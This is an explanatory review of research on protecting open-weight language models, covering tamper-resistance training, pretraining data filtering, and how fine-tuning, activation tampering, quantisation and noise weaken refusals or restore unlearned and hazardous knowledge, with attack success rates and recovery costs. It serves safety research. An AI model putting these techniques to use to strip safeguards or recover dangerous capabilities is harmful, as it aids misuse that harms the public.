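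TamperBench tests only whether a model refuses harmful requests. TAR's developers focused on hazardous knowledge and made much weaker claims about refusals, so TAR's poor result doesn't contradict their main claim the way the 2025 retests did. The benchmark does show that methods for protecting refusals have progressed much less than their developers' own tests suggested.

### Newer defences and attacks without fine-tuning

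TAR trains a model against simulated attacks designed in advance. *AntiDote* (2025) instead uses a second network that learns to attack the model during training. This network generates malicious LoRA matrices based on the model's internal signals, while the model learns to stay safe with those matrices attached. Its developers tested the defence against 52 attacks and report that it was up to 27.4% more robust than earlier methods, with a loss of less than 0.5% on tests of general ability.

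An attacker that keeps learning is a sensible improvement, because fresh attacks during training helped image classifiers and language models. It could still settle on a narrow range of attacks, as the one that He and colleagues trained against Qwen did. Hossain and colleagues also didn't test AntiDote. Its small loss of ability is impressive if it holds up, but TAR's developers had also reported strong results.

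SEAM, another recent method, tries to make tampering self-defeating. A small gradient step of size η that lowers the harmful loss L_harm changes the loss on useful tasks, L_use, by approximately

−η ∇L_harm · ∇L_use.

If the two slopes point in opposite directions, this quantity is positive and the model gets worse at useful tasks as it becomes more harmful. SEAM trains the model to have opposing slopes, so that an attacker who fine-tunes it to be harmful will also ruin its usefulness.

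The trap works only if the attacker fine-tunes the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, May 2026) reported that well-known methods that need little compute and no fine-tuning raised attack success rates against models defended with TAR or SEAM from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The "below 10%" figure is from the abstract, but on one benchmark a TAR model complied with 29% of harmful requests before any attack. The rates for the strongest method are also higher because the attacker could try up to 96 variants on each request and needed only one to work.

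TAR generally held up better than SEAM, although the paper gives conflicting figures for TAR. Kuo and colleagues argue that both defences fail because the model still has the harmful knowledge it learned in pretraining, so an attacker only has to get past the refusal. Adding one of the attacks to the training reduced success rates by only 10% to 20%, which suggests that each defence protects mainly against the kinds of tampering its developers included in training.

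### What tampering can reveal about unseen prompts

Tampering tests may be worth running even on a model whose parameters will never leave the developer's servers. Che and colleagues compared five attacks that change a model's input with six that tamper with the model itself. They found that the success of the tampering attacks predicted the success of input attacks held out of the analysis. The predictions were conservative, in that tampering usually did at least as much damage as the input attacks.

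A prompt can affect the output only through the model's internal signals, so an attacker who can set those signals directly can, in principle, reproduce the effect of any prompt and produce effects that no prompt could. Finding the right change to the signals is easier than finding the right words because gradients can guide the search. A safeguard that survives strong tampering should therefore be unlikely to fail on prompts that nobody has tried yet.

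The history of Circuit Breakers supports this. The method withstood Che and colleagues' prompt attacks but not their tampering, and Nasr and colleagues later defeated it with prompts alone. The tampering result was therefore a better warning than the earlier prompt result, even for developers of closed models, though the two studies measured different things.

The relationship applies only to the same kind of harm under both sorts of attack. TAR's biosecurity model became more willing to answer other harmful requests even as it resisted some tampering. A poor tampering result can also overstate the danger of a closed model, since a prompt that would do equal damage may not exist or may be too hard to find. For a developer deciding where to look for problems, though, an overestimate of the danger is probably more useful than an underestimate.

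### Estimating the worst case before release

A developer that expects attackers to remove a model's safeguards can estimate how dangerous the model would be without them. OpenAI did this in 2025 before releasing its gpt-oss models with open weights, and described the method in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. It fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as an attacker might, training it with web browsing for the biology tasks and in a coding environment for the cybersecurity tasks.

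The resulting models did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have let attackers do slightly more in biology, but it didn't substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI says these findings contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

The method avoids the mistake that undermined the early claims for TAR, because it doesn't count a safeguard as protection if attackers may be able to remove it. It also measures whether a tampered model could help someone do something dangerous that they couldn't already do, which is the most important harm. TamperBench's harmfulness score can't show this, because a small model may answer every harmful request and still know too little to be much help.

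Like any attack test's result, though, the estimate is only a lower bound. OpenAI's researchers had expertise and computing power that few attackers could match in 2025, but attackers have unlimited time, and data and tools keep improving. The comparison with o3 and other open models was also made at one point in time, while the release is permanent. OpenAI, which wanted to publish the model, also ran the tests and decided how much risk was acceptable.

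A developer that gets a worrying result from such a test can keep the model's weights private, or try to make a version that lacks the dangerous ability. On the evidence so far, training the finished model to resist tampering would not be enough to make an open release safe.

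## Models that were never taught the dangerous material

Developers can try to keep a model from learning a dangerous ability by filtering hazardous documents out of its data before pretraining starts. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) argues for this approach on the grounds that language models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining and that developers find it hard to remove that knowledge afterwards.

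In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of this idea. They trained language models from scratch without text related to biological weapons, then tried to teach them the missing material. The filtered models resisted hostile fine-tuning far better than models the same researchers hardened after pretraining. This method has stronger evidence than any other that works through the parameters, although studies from 2026 suggest that its protection can be undone with little effort.

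### The filter and the models

Running a large model over hundreds of millions of documents would cost too much, so most of the filtering relied on a simple word search:

1. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers that experts had linked to biological threats. The researchers kept 6,178 terms that were much more typical of those papers than of general biology.
2. A program searched every document for these terms and kept any document with fewer than two of them. Over 90% of documents passed at this point.
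3. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read the rest and rejected any that it scored above a deliberately low threshold.

Even when the researchers applied every step to all of the data, filtering added less than 1% to the computing cost of training.

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, with 500 billion in the main phase and 50 billion in a last phase that contained more science and more worked instructions. The "strong" filter did not use the classifier and discarded every document that contained two or more of the terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the last. The "weak" filter used the classifier in the last phase only, and removed 4.96% of the documents there. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text more than once, so that all the models trained on the same amount.

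The main test was WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The test is easy to game, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, while guessing should score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the 405 of 1,273 questions that three other language models had all answered correctly from the answer options alone. In a second version, they hid the options and checked which answer the model assigned the highest probability. The table gives scores in percent, and the last column averages four tests of general knowledge and common sense.

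| Model | Dangerous knowledge, options shown | Dangerous knowledge, options hidden | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97 | 36.34 | 56.05 |
| Strong filter | 35.37 | 24.44 | 55.53 |
| Weak filter | 33.99 | 26.77 | 57.88 |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden. With the options shown, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, though some of that advantage may come from skill at multiple-choice tests. Extra practice on other multiple-choice questions raised the filtered and unfiltered models' scores by about two points each, so unfamiliarity with such tests doesn't explain the filtered models' lower scores.

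The unfiltered model also had fairly little of the dangerous knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size trained on far more data, scored 64.63% on the same questions with the options shown. The filter therefore had less knowledge to keep out than it would have in a competitive model.

### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues applied Circuit Breakers to the unfiltered model, alone and combined with training against an attacker who disturbs the model's internal signals. They left out TAR because it takes a lot of computation and damages the model's other abilities.

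The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on the kind of biology papers the filter was designed to remove, for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this attack best, and the researchers reported a more than tenfold improvement over the other defences. The filtered models also did best under the other kinds of tampering, except when the researchers altered their internal signals and tested them with the answer options shown.

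The paper compares this attack with those in ten earlier papers that tried to restore hazardous biology knowledge by fine-tuning. The longest earlier attack ran for 3,000 steps, and four of the papers stopped at 20 steps or fewer. The comparison omits the 5,000-step attacks in the first version of the TAR paper. Counting steps exaggerates the difference, because the number of examples per step varies. The attack on the filtered models was still the most demanding test of its kind, processing 160,000 examples (10,000 steps of 16 examples each), while the two largest earlier attacks processed at most 64,000 each.

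The difference was even clearer with harmless fine-tuning. Training on Wikipedia articles did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of dangerous biology, but it quickly made Circuit Breakers stop working. An insurance company that fine-tuned a filtered model on its claims letters would be very unlikely to give it that knowledge by accident.

Ten thousand steps is not much for a deliberate attacker, since, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, describe the same result as the amount of training needed to recover the lost performance, and estimate that the computing would cost less than $100. This estimate assumes the attacker already has suitable text, which O'Brien and colleagues expect to be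 harder to obtain than the computing. WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to develop, and truly dangerous material may be much harder to assemble.

### Absent and suppressed knowledge

Suppose a model has learned N facts, and later training blocks all of them in the same way. An attacker who finds a few examples that undo the block recovers all N facts, including those not in the examples. If the model never learned the facts, the attacker has to teach them to the model, and the amount of text needed grows with N.

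This would explain why fine-tuning on harmless text largely restored the hazardous knowledge in the retests of TAR and RepNoise, but not in the filtered models.

A model can work out some of the knowledge missing from its training data from what it has learned. Maiwald and colleagues found an example in protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. They removed all viral proteins and their close relatives from the training data, which made their largest model worse at predicting how mutations affect viruses. Fine-tuning it on measurements from non-viral proteins then closed 63% of the original gap between it and the unfiltered model. The unfiltered model also improved with the same data and stayed ahead, so the filter still had some effect.

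Absence also lasts only until someone supplies the missing text. Recent studies measure this by the smallest amount of fine-tuning, n, for which

L(pₙ) ≤ L(p̄),

where L is the loss on text from the forbidden subject, pₙ is the filtered model after n tokens of fine-tuning on that subject, and p̄ is a model trained on unfiltered data.

### Later results with other subjects and methods

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They filtered individual tokens so that they could hide, for example, a single sentence on food-borne disease in an article about hydroponic farming, instead of having to keep or discard the whole article.

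The largest model trained with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Both methods had more effect on larger models, which is encouraging because many safeguards don't improve with scale.

The fine-tuning results were less favourable to document filtering, the method used in *Deep Ignorance*. Restoring the largest model's medical knowledge took 13 times as many tokens after the best form of token filtering as after the unlearning method RMU, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites the tenfold advantage that O'Brien and colleagues reported for document filtering, but that advantage may depend on the subject, the defence used for comparison and how recovery is measured.

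Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found that further training could undo document filtering with even less data. They removed the most medical fifth of their pretraining data, measured in tokens, and trained a model with about a billion parameters on the rest. The model then needed only 0.10 million tokens of medical papers to match the unfiltered model's loss on such papers, about 1/3,000 of the amount used in the *Deep Ignorance* attack. Matching this loss is probably easier than learning to answer difficult questions, because a model can predict medical papers better just by learning their style, but the gap is still very large.

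Their own method, DETER, combines absence with suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the filtered data, the program takes one step on some of the removed medical documents in the direction that makes the model worse at predicting them. In its simplest form the step is

p → p + cη∇L(p),

which is an ordinary gradient step with the sign reversed and a multiplier, c, for its strength. The table compares methods at the largest size. The middle columns show how much the loss on correct answers rose compared with the unfiltered model, so a good method has a high figure for medicine and low ones elsewhere.

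| Method | General questions | Biology questions | Medical questions | Medical text needed to recover (million tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.03 | 0.44 | 1.27 | 0.10 |
| Token filtering | 0.12 | 1.01 | 3.04 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.16 | 1.13 | 4.69 | 0.15 |
| DETER | 0.16 | 0.59 | 4.09 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, recovery took about 20 times as many tokens with DETER as with filtering alone, compared with 3 times as many in the smallest. DETER's total there was 2.09 million tokens, still under 1% of what O'Brien and colleagues used. RMU barely helped at any size, even though it raised the loss on medical questions more than DETER did in the largest model. Suppression therefore seems to last longer when it happens throughout pretraining.

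The protein models were also cheap to restore. Fine-tuning on the removed viral sequences brought the 3-billion-parameter model back to the unfiltered model's level for $47 to $79 of computing. The cost rose steeply with size, from almost nothing for the smallest models, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become an obstacle for much larger ones. But most of the relevant sequences are public, so an attacker wouldn't face the shortage of data that O'Brien and colleagues rely on. The study measured how well the models predicted properties of viral proteins, which is only loosely related to whether they could help someone cause harm.

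None of these experiments used a model near the current frontier. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend towards stronger protection could reverse, because a capable enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few documents that a filter misses, or from a handful of examples in its prompt.

### Supplying the missing information in the prompt

A filter changes what a model learns, but a search tool can put the missing information into its input. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from the collection of papers they had used in the fine-tuning attacks and had another language model write a question about each. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt, because they could still understand and use facts they had not learned in training.

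Models defended with Circuit Breakers, by contrast, resisted answering even when the abstract contained the answer, because the defence disrupts how a model processes text on the subject, wherever the text comes from. Adding Circuit Breakers to a filtered model therefore protected it against both harmless fine-tuning and supplied passages. The combination also did better than filtering alone when the attacker put 16 worked examples in the prompt or altered the model's internal signals.

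The combination of data filtering and Circuit Breakers failed when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. Fine-tuning can undo Circuit Breakers, and the abstract provides the facts that the filter kept out. No model in the study withstood this combined attack.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone with a search tool could read the papers without a model's help, so the model may add little. That is reassuring if the hard part is finding a fact, but less so if it is understanding and applying many papers, which stronger models do better.

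The researchers also tried to strengthen the filter by adding false information about biological threats to the last phase of training. The false documents slowed relearning slightly on one test, but more often raised the models' scores on questions about dangerous biology. They suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

A developer would usually want a filtered model to refuse dangerous questions as well as lack the answers. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with the best form of token filtering refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in other refusals. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Filtering whole documents may therefore make it harder to train a model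 afterwards to refuse only dangerous questions.

### Harms that a filter can reach

Filtering works best on specific knowledge that appears in a small share of documents. Toxic language and willingness to obey a harmful request don't depend on such knowledge. Maini and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on data without toxic and harmful text, and O'Brien and colleagues later attacked it alongside an unfiltered version. The filtered model was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than the unfiltered one, and it was much easier to corrupt with prompts that contained examples of compliance.

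O'Brien and colleagues tentatively conclude that filtering training data can keep a model from learning precise knowledge but not general tendencies. The evidence comes from small models, but the distinction makes sense. A model learns to follow instructions from every kind of instruction, so a developer couldn't stop it from following bad ones by removing a small set of documents.

Misuse of general skills, such as writing phishing emails or opening patients' records without permission, raises the same difficulty, because filtering out the abilities involved would remove most of what makes the model useful.

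Even for scientific knowledge, a developer has to guess which documents to filter out. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes filtering training data as one of the most durable defences, but says researchers haven't established which content produces which capabilities.

### The cost to legitimate science

According to the same framework, filtering does not reduce performance on unrelated tasks. Experiments show that it can reduce performance on related ones. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, filtering out medical documents hardly affected the model's performance on general questions but clearly made it worse at biology. Rathi and Radford also found that token filtering slightly reduced performance in biology, but not in more distant subjects.

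O'Brien and colleagues reported only minor effects on ordinary biology, which they tested with high-school and college questions. They left out virology and medical genetics because these subjects overlap so much with the dangerous material. The useful knowledge that a virologist loses may therefore be what the developer meant to remove.

The filter also removed a lot by mistake. Random samples of the rejected documents included research on Crohn's disease and hepatitis B, an encyclopaedia entry on combining antibiotics, and an article about a basketball tournament cancelled during the pandemic. O'Brien and colleagues consider this a solvable engineering problem. A more precise filter would probably keep the basketball article, but it would be harder to separate the hepatitis research from knowledge that could help an attacker.

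A developer that keeps its model's parameters private can give trusted users knowledge that it withholds from the public. Rathi and Radford suggest offering the public a filtered version and trusted users a complete one. The developer could make the complete version fairly cheaply by training the filtered one on the missing text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving only trusted users access to a database of the missing information. If the developer releases the parameters, a virologist and an attacker download the same file, and either can restore the missing knowledge with the right papers. Maiwald and colleagues therefore suggest that controlling access to the most dangerous data may also be necessary.

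## Models compressed after safety training or unlearning

Fine-tuning can bring back dangerous knowledge because the model learns from new examples, but plain compression involves no training. When the insurance company's engineer quantises a model for the assessors' phones, the program only rounds the model's parameters. Yet this rounding alone can weaken refusals and restore text that unlearning had suppressed.

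### How rounding undoes small changes

Models usually store each parameter with 16 bits. With only N bits, a parameter can take at most 2ᴺ values, which is 256 for 8 bits and 16 for 4 bits. The program takes a block of parameters w, spaces the permitted values evenly and moves each parameter to the nearest one:

Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), with a step of Δ = max|w| / 2ᴺ⁻¹.

If the largest parameter in a block is 0.16, the 4-bit step is 0.16/8 = 0.02, and a parameter of 0.113 rounds to 0.12. If unlearning had moved that parameter to 0.116, it would still round to 0.12, so the compressed model would lose that part of the unlearning. At 8 bits the step is 0.00125. The original parameter rounds to 0.1125 and the unlearned one to 0.11625, so the difference remains.

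Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave this explanation in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, the first thorough study of the problem. A change smaller than the step can still show up after rounding if it crosses the midpoint between two rounded values, so their statement that a change must exceed the step is slightly too strong. For example, a parameter that moves from 0.109 to 0.111 crosses the midpoint between 0.10 and 0.12, so rounding turns a change of 0.002 into one of 0.02. If parameters lie at random positions between midpoints, a change of size d has a d/Δ chance of crossing one, where Δ is the step. For a change of 0.003 and a step of 0.02, that is 15%. The other 85% of parameters round to the same values as they would have without unlearning, while the 15% move almost seven times as far as unlearning moved them. Rounding therefore preserves the average change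 but scrambles the fine adjustments that unlearning made.

Methods that protect a model's usefulness are the most exposed, because they keep their changes small. They usually look for parameters that minimise

L_forget + α · L_retain,

where L_forget is high if the model still knows the unwanted material, L_retain is high if it has lost useful knowledge, and α sets the balance. The second term holds the parameters near their original values. Developers also take tiny gradient steps to avoid ruining the model. Three common unlearning benchmarks use a step size η of at most 0.00001, compared with a peak of 0.0003 when Meta trained Llama 3 8B.

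### Forgotten text that returned at 4 bits

Zhang and colleagues tested six unlearning methods on MUSE, a benchmark with two tasks. The first is to make a model forget a set of BBC news articles. The second is to make it forget the Harry Potter novels but retain information from a fan website about them.

The six methods are variants of two basic ones, gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation (NPO), each run alone or with one of two protections for useful knowledge. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training to make the text to be forgotten less probable. NPO treats that text as a bad answer to avoid, and limits how far the model drifts from the original. The first protection is continued training on the material to keep, and the second is a penalty for changing the model's predictions on that material.

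The table gives results for the novels. The recitation score measures how closely the model continues a passage in the original words, and the usefulness score measures how well it answers questions about the fan website. Both run from 0 to 100.

| Model | Recitation, full precision | Recitation, 8-bit | Recitation, 4-bit | Usefulness, full precision | Usefulness, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
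| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 | 66.9 | 50.5 |
| Never trained on the novels | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 | 74.5 | 62.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent, continued training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 | 44.2 | 51.9 |
| Gradient ascent, prediction penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 | 33.7 | 51.3 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 17.8 |
| NPO, continued training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 | 58.6 | 53.2 |
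| NPO, prediction penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 | 35.1 | 50.4 |

Compressing the models to 8 bits hardly changed how much they recited, but at 4 bits, three of the four protected models recited most of what the compressed original could. Gradient ascent used on its own withstood compression, but only because it had left the model unable to answer anything.

Across both tasks, the protected models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget when run at full precision, and 83% when compressed to 4 bits. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites this as recovery of "up to 83%", but 83% is the average, and some individual results were higher. On the novels, the model trained with gradient ascent and the prediction penalty kept 13% at full precision and 89% at 4 bits. The 89% is that model's score of 75.6 divided by the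 compressed original's 85.3, because compression had also removed some of the original's memory.

These percentages understate forgetting on tests where a model can score well without having seen the text. On questions about the novels, the model never trained on them scored 28.9 and the original scored 59.4, so a model with nothing to forget would appear to have kept 49%. The recitation scores are better evidence because the gap between those two models is much wider. They also show that rounding brought back only text the model had once learned, since the model never trained on the novels recited no more at 4 bits than before rounding.

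Usefulness rose after compression in three of the four protected models. This fits the explanation: if rounding returns parameters to their original values, it should also undo the accidental damage from unlearning. An even clearer example is RMU, the unlearning method that TAR's developers used for comparison, which left the model unable to answer any of the questions about the fan website. Compressing that model to 4 bits raised its usefulness from 0 to 41.8 and its recitation score from 14.2 to 50.5.

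More careful rounding with GPTQ and AWQ, popular methods that use sample text to reduce rounding errors, didn't help. On the news articles, gradient ascent with the prediction penalty had a recitation score of 14.1 at full precision, 33.8 after plain 4-bit rounding, 33.2 after GPTQ and 33.7 after AWQ. The sample text is general, so reducing errors on it doesn't specifically preserve the unlearning.

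The amount recovered varied with the unlearning method on a second benchmark, RWKU, which tests whether a model has forgotten famous people. The original model scored 76.4 on questions about them. After gradient ascent, 4-bit rounding raised the score from 27.6 to 49.3, but after NPO it rose only from 36.1 to 42.7.

### Unlearning that survives compression

An obvious remedy is to make larger changes, but large changes to the whole model damage its other abilities. Zhang and colleagues therefore proposed SURE, which makes large changes to a few parts of the model. It first calculates

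sᵢ = ‖∇L_forget‖ for the parameters of module i,

where a module is a part of a layer, such as one of its attention units. A high sᵢ means that changing the module would have a strong effect on the unwanted knowledge. SURE updates only the highest-scoring modules, typically the top 1% or 10%, and takes gradient steps ten times as large as before.

SURE greatly reduced recitation by the 4-bit models. The recitation score fell from 75.6 to 16.4 for gradient ascent with the prediction penalty, and from 66.0 to 0.0 for NPO with continued training. Usefulness also fell, from 51.3 to 35.5 and from 53.2 to 43.2 respectively. For NPO with the prediction penalty, recitation fell from 70.9 to 16.1, but the compressed model retained knowledge of what happened in the novels and answered questions about them slightly better than it had without SURE. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the results are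 highly sensitive to the choice of settings.

Later papers confirm the weakness and propose other ways to avoid it. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) found the same pattern on Llama-2-7B, with severe losses at 4 bits and results close to full precision at 8 bits. It proposes confining the unlearning to the small matrices that LoRA adds. *QUAIL* (2026) adds a loss term designed to push the effects of unlearning across the rounding boundaries.

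*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) looks for parameters in a flat region of the loss landscape, where rounding errors have little effect on the forgetting. It reports an improvement over SURE of up to 8.0% in the gap between retained and forgotten knowledge. But its figures for SURE exactly match those from 2024, so they were probably copied rather than produced by a new run. The comparison therefore isn't an independent test of SURE.

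Some newer methods withstand rounding without a special remedy. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) tested one such method, MASC, on the two MUSE tasks. At 4 bits, its recitation scores were 5.79 on the news articles and 0.87 on the novels, both lower than those of compressed models that had never seen the texts. Some knowledge did return after rounding. MASC's score on questions about the news rose from 19.37 to 28.80, still below the 35.35 scored by the model trained without the articles.

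*KUDA* (2026) presents a method that changes how a model internally represents the unwanted knowledge. *KUDA* found no consistent recovery of that knowledge at 8 or 4 bits, including on WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge test that O'Brien and colleagues used. The model lost some usefulness at 4 bits. These results come from the methods' own developers, but they are good evidence that the 83% figure applies to a group of methods from 2024 and not to unlearning in general.

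### Refusals at lower precision

Rounding errors can also disrupt a model's refusals. *Aligned but Fragile*, published in May 2026, measured this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. It compared rounding the parameters alone with also rounding the activations, the internal signals that pass between layers while the model runs. Rounding activations makes a model faster. The paper also tested adding random noise to the parameters or the activations, for comparison.

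They also scored the answers with HarmBench's classifier, with the safety model Llama Guard 3, and by checking whether the answer lacked a standard refusal phrase. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of requests on which the model failed, and the last gives its average accuracy on 11 ordinary tasks.

| Change to the model | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard 3 | No refusal phrase | Ordinary tasks |
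|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 | 8.3 | 13.3 | 67.8 |
| 4-bit parameters | 21.0 | 18.3 | 22.8 | 65.3 |
| 4-bit parameters and activations | 25.7 | 37.0 | 41.3 | 56.0 |
| Strongest parameter noise | 16.7 | 22.3 | 28.3 | 59.9 |
| Strongest activation noise | 23.3 | 62.7 | 56.0 | 51.8 |

Rounding only the parameters roughly doubled the failure rate by all three measures but lowered accuracy on ordinary tasks by only 2.5 points. An engineer who tested only ordinary tasks would probably have approved the compressed model. Agnihotri and colleagues found a similar mismatch in Qwen3-4B.

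The other rows are harder to interpret. Under the strongest activation noise, the failure rate was almost 40 points higher by Llama Guard's count than by the HarmBench classifier's. The model had also become much less competent, so some of its answers may have been too garbled to count as either refusals or useful help.

#### Comparing compression methods

Wee and colleagues compared several ways of rounding both parameters and activations to 4 bits. Plain rounding and GPTQ are the simplest in their comparison. The newer methods first rearrange the numbers so that rounding does less harm. If a layer multiplies its parameters W by activations X, the program can insert a matrix T and its inverse without changing the result:

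WX = (WT)(T⁻¹X).

It then rounds WT and T⁻¹X. A good choice of T spreads out unusually large values, which would otherwise force the rounding steps to be wide. Most methods choose T to keep the compressed model's outputs close to the original's, without specifically accounting for safety.

Wee and colleagues' own method, CAQ, adds a second aim. They calculate

L = D(safe, compressed) − α · D(pretrained, compressed),

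where D measures how far the compressed model's next-token probabilities are from those of another model. Minimising L pulls the compressed model towards the safety-trained one and pushes it away from the pretrained one. The second term covers only the 500 tokens on which the safe and pretrained models disagree most, since those are the likeliest to reflect safety training. CAQ needs no safety examples, and compressing Llama-2-7B took 26 minutes on one chip, compared with 22 for the method it builds on.

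The table gives the percentages for Llama-3.1-8B. SafetyBench tests whether a model recognises what is safe.

| Version | SafetyBench | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-trained, full precision | 62.6 | 68.0 |
| Pretrained only, full precision | 50.3 | 67.2 |
| Plain rounding | 37.5 | 34.9 |
| GPTQ | 36.6 | 36.5 |
| DuQuant | 51.6 | 62.3 |
| QuaRot | 54.8 | 63.0 |
| SpinQuant | 54.9 | 64.6 |
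| OSTQuant | 57.5 | 65.3 |
| CAQ | 60.1 | 65.5 |

Some loss of safety seems typical at 4 bits, but the amount depends heavily on the method. Plain rounding and GPTQ broke the model in general, so their low safety scores are weak evidence about safety in particular. OSTQuant kept about 59% of the safety-trained model's advantage over the pretrained one, and CAQ about 80%. The best method for one model may have little advantage on another. On Qwen2-7B, CAQ scored 66.8 and OSTQuant 66.5, compared with 69.4 at full precision.

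CAQ's lead on Llama may be partly luck, because Wee and colleagues tried five values of α and reported the best, 0.75. The score was 58.1 at α = 0.5 and 59.0 at α = 1, an uneven pattern that suggests differences of a point or two are unreliable. SafetyBench also measures knowledge about safety, which a model can have without refusing anything. In a separate test on Qwen2-7B, CAQ did resist jailbreaks better than the other methods. The insurance company's engineer would still need to run refusal tests on the compressed file that goes onto the phones, since a good score for another model compressed in the same way could be misleading.

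#### Using compression to repair refusals

In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) use compression to restore refusals that a model has lost through fine-tuning. They record how the safe model's activations differ between harmful and harmless requests, and fit a boundary between the two groups at each layer. After fine-tuning, the groups overlap more. Q-realign then adjusts the rounding program's scaling and clipping to push the activations for harmful requests back to their side of the boundary, while keeping those for harmless requests almost unchanged.

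Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca with between 0% and 20% harmful examples mixed in. The average harmful score was 37.3% after fine-tuning and 7.6% after their defence, Q-realign, compressed the model to 8 bits. The best alternative defence scored 12.7%. Q-realign reduced accuracy on a knowledge test by less than a point and took about 40 minutes on a single consumer graphics card. On Gemma2-9B, it lowered the harmful score from 67.1% to 4.0%.

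This is good evidence that compression doesn't have to weaken safety. It doesn't show that ordinary 8-bit rounding is harmless, because the main comparison kept the other models at full precision. The accuracy tests also wouldn't show whether the repaired model had started refusing harmless requests. The method needs a safe version of the model from before fine-tuning, which the insurance company would have if it kept the file it downloaded.

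### Random noise in the activations

Rounding is one particular disturbance, and a researcher can use random noise to test how well refusals withstand disturbance in general. Shahani and Scheutz (2025), in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, replaced the activations Aₗ at every layer l with

Aₗ + ε, where ε is random noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

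In one experiment, researchers added noise to models' internal signals while leaving the parameters and the harmful requests unchanged. They increased the noise until the models' behaviour changed but their answers still made sense. The noise increased harmful output by up to 27% and had a significant effect in most of the open-weight models tested. Because the noise did not specifically target refusals, the result suggests that many refusals depend on fairly precise internal signals.

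Qwen2.5-7B was an exception. As the noise increased, it went from refusing to writing nonsense without first giving harmful answers. Shahani and Scheutz suggest that its developers' use of reinforcement learning embedded safety more deeply. That is possible, but Qwen2.5 was also pretrained on far more data than Qwen2, and one model isn't enough to separate the two causes. Model size didn't reliably predict resilience. Gemma 7B was less resilient than Gemma 2B, while the newer Gemma-2 27B was much more resilient.

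The researchers also claim that deeper safety training gives no extra protection, but they based this on an experiment with maths training. They trained versions of Gemma 2B on school maths problems for different lengths of time and found that all of them did about equally badly under heavy noise. Refusals might behave the same way, but the experiment didn't test them. The researchers used Llama Guard 2 to identify harmful answers. It may classify incoherent text as harmful, though they checked responses by hand to limit this problem.

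### Training a model to tolerate disturbance

If small disturbances break refusals, a developer can include them in safety training. *Aligned but Fragile* proposes doing this briefly at the end. After 100 ordinary gradient steps of extra safety training, the program picks a random direction v in parameter space and calculates

g = v · [L(p + βv) − L(p − βv)] / 2β.

The method shifts the model's parameters p slightly in a random direction and in the opposite direction, measures the safety loss L at both points, and moves p towards the point with the lower loss. Repeating this with new random directions lowers the average loss around p, so the model should lose less safety when rounding changes its parameters slightly. The method changes only the layers where noise and rounding damage safety most. The table gives failure rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in percent, as judged by the HarmBench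 classifier.

| Version | Original | After extra safety training | After the final refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 10.7 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| 4-bit parameters | 21.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 4-bit parameters and activations | 25.7 | 14.7 | 12.3 |

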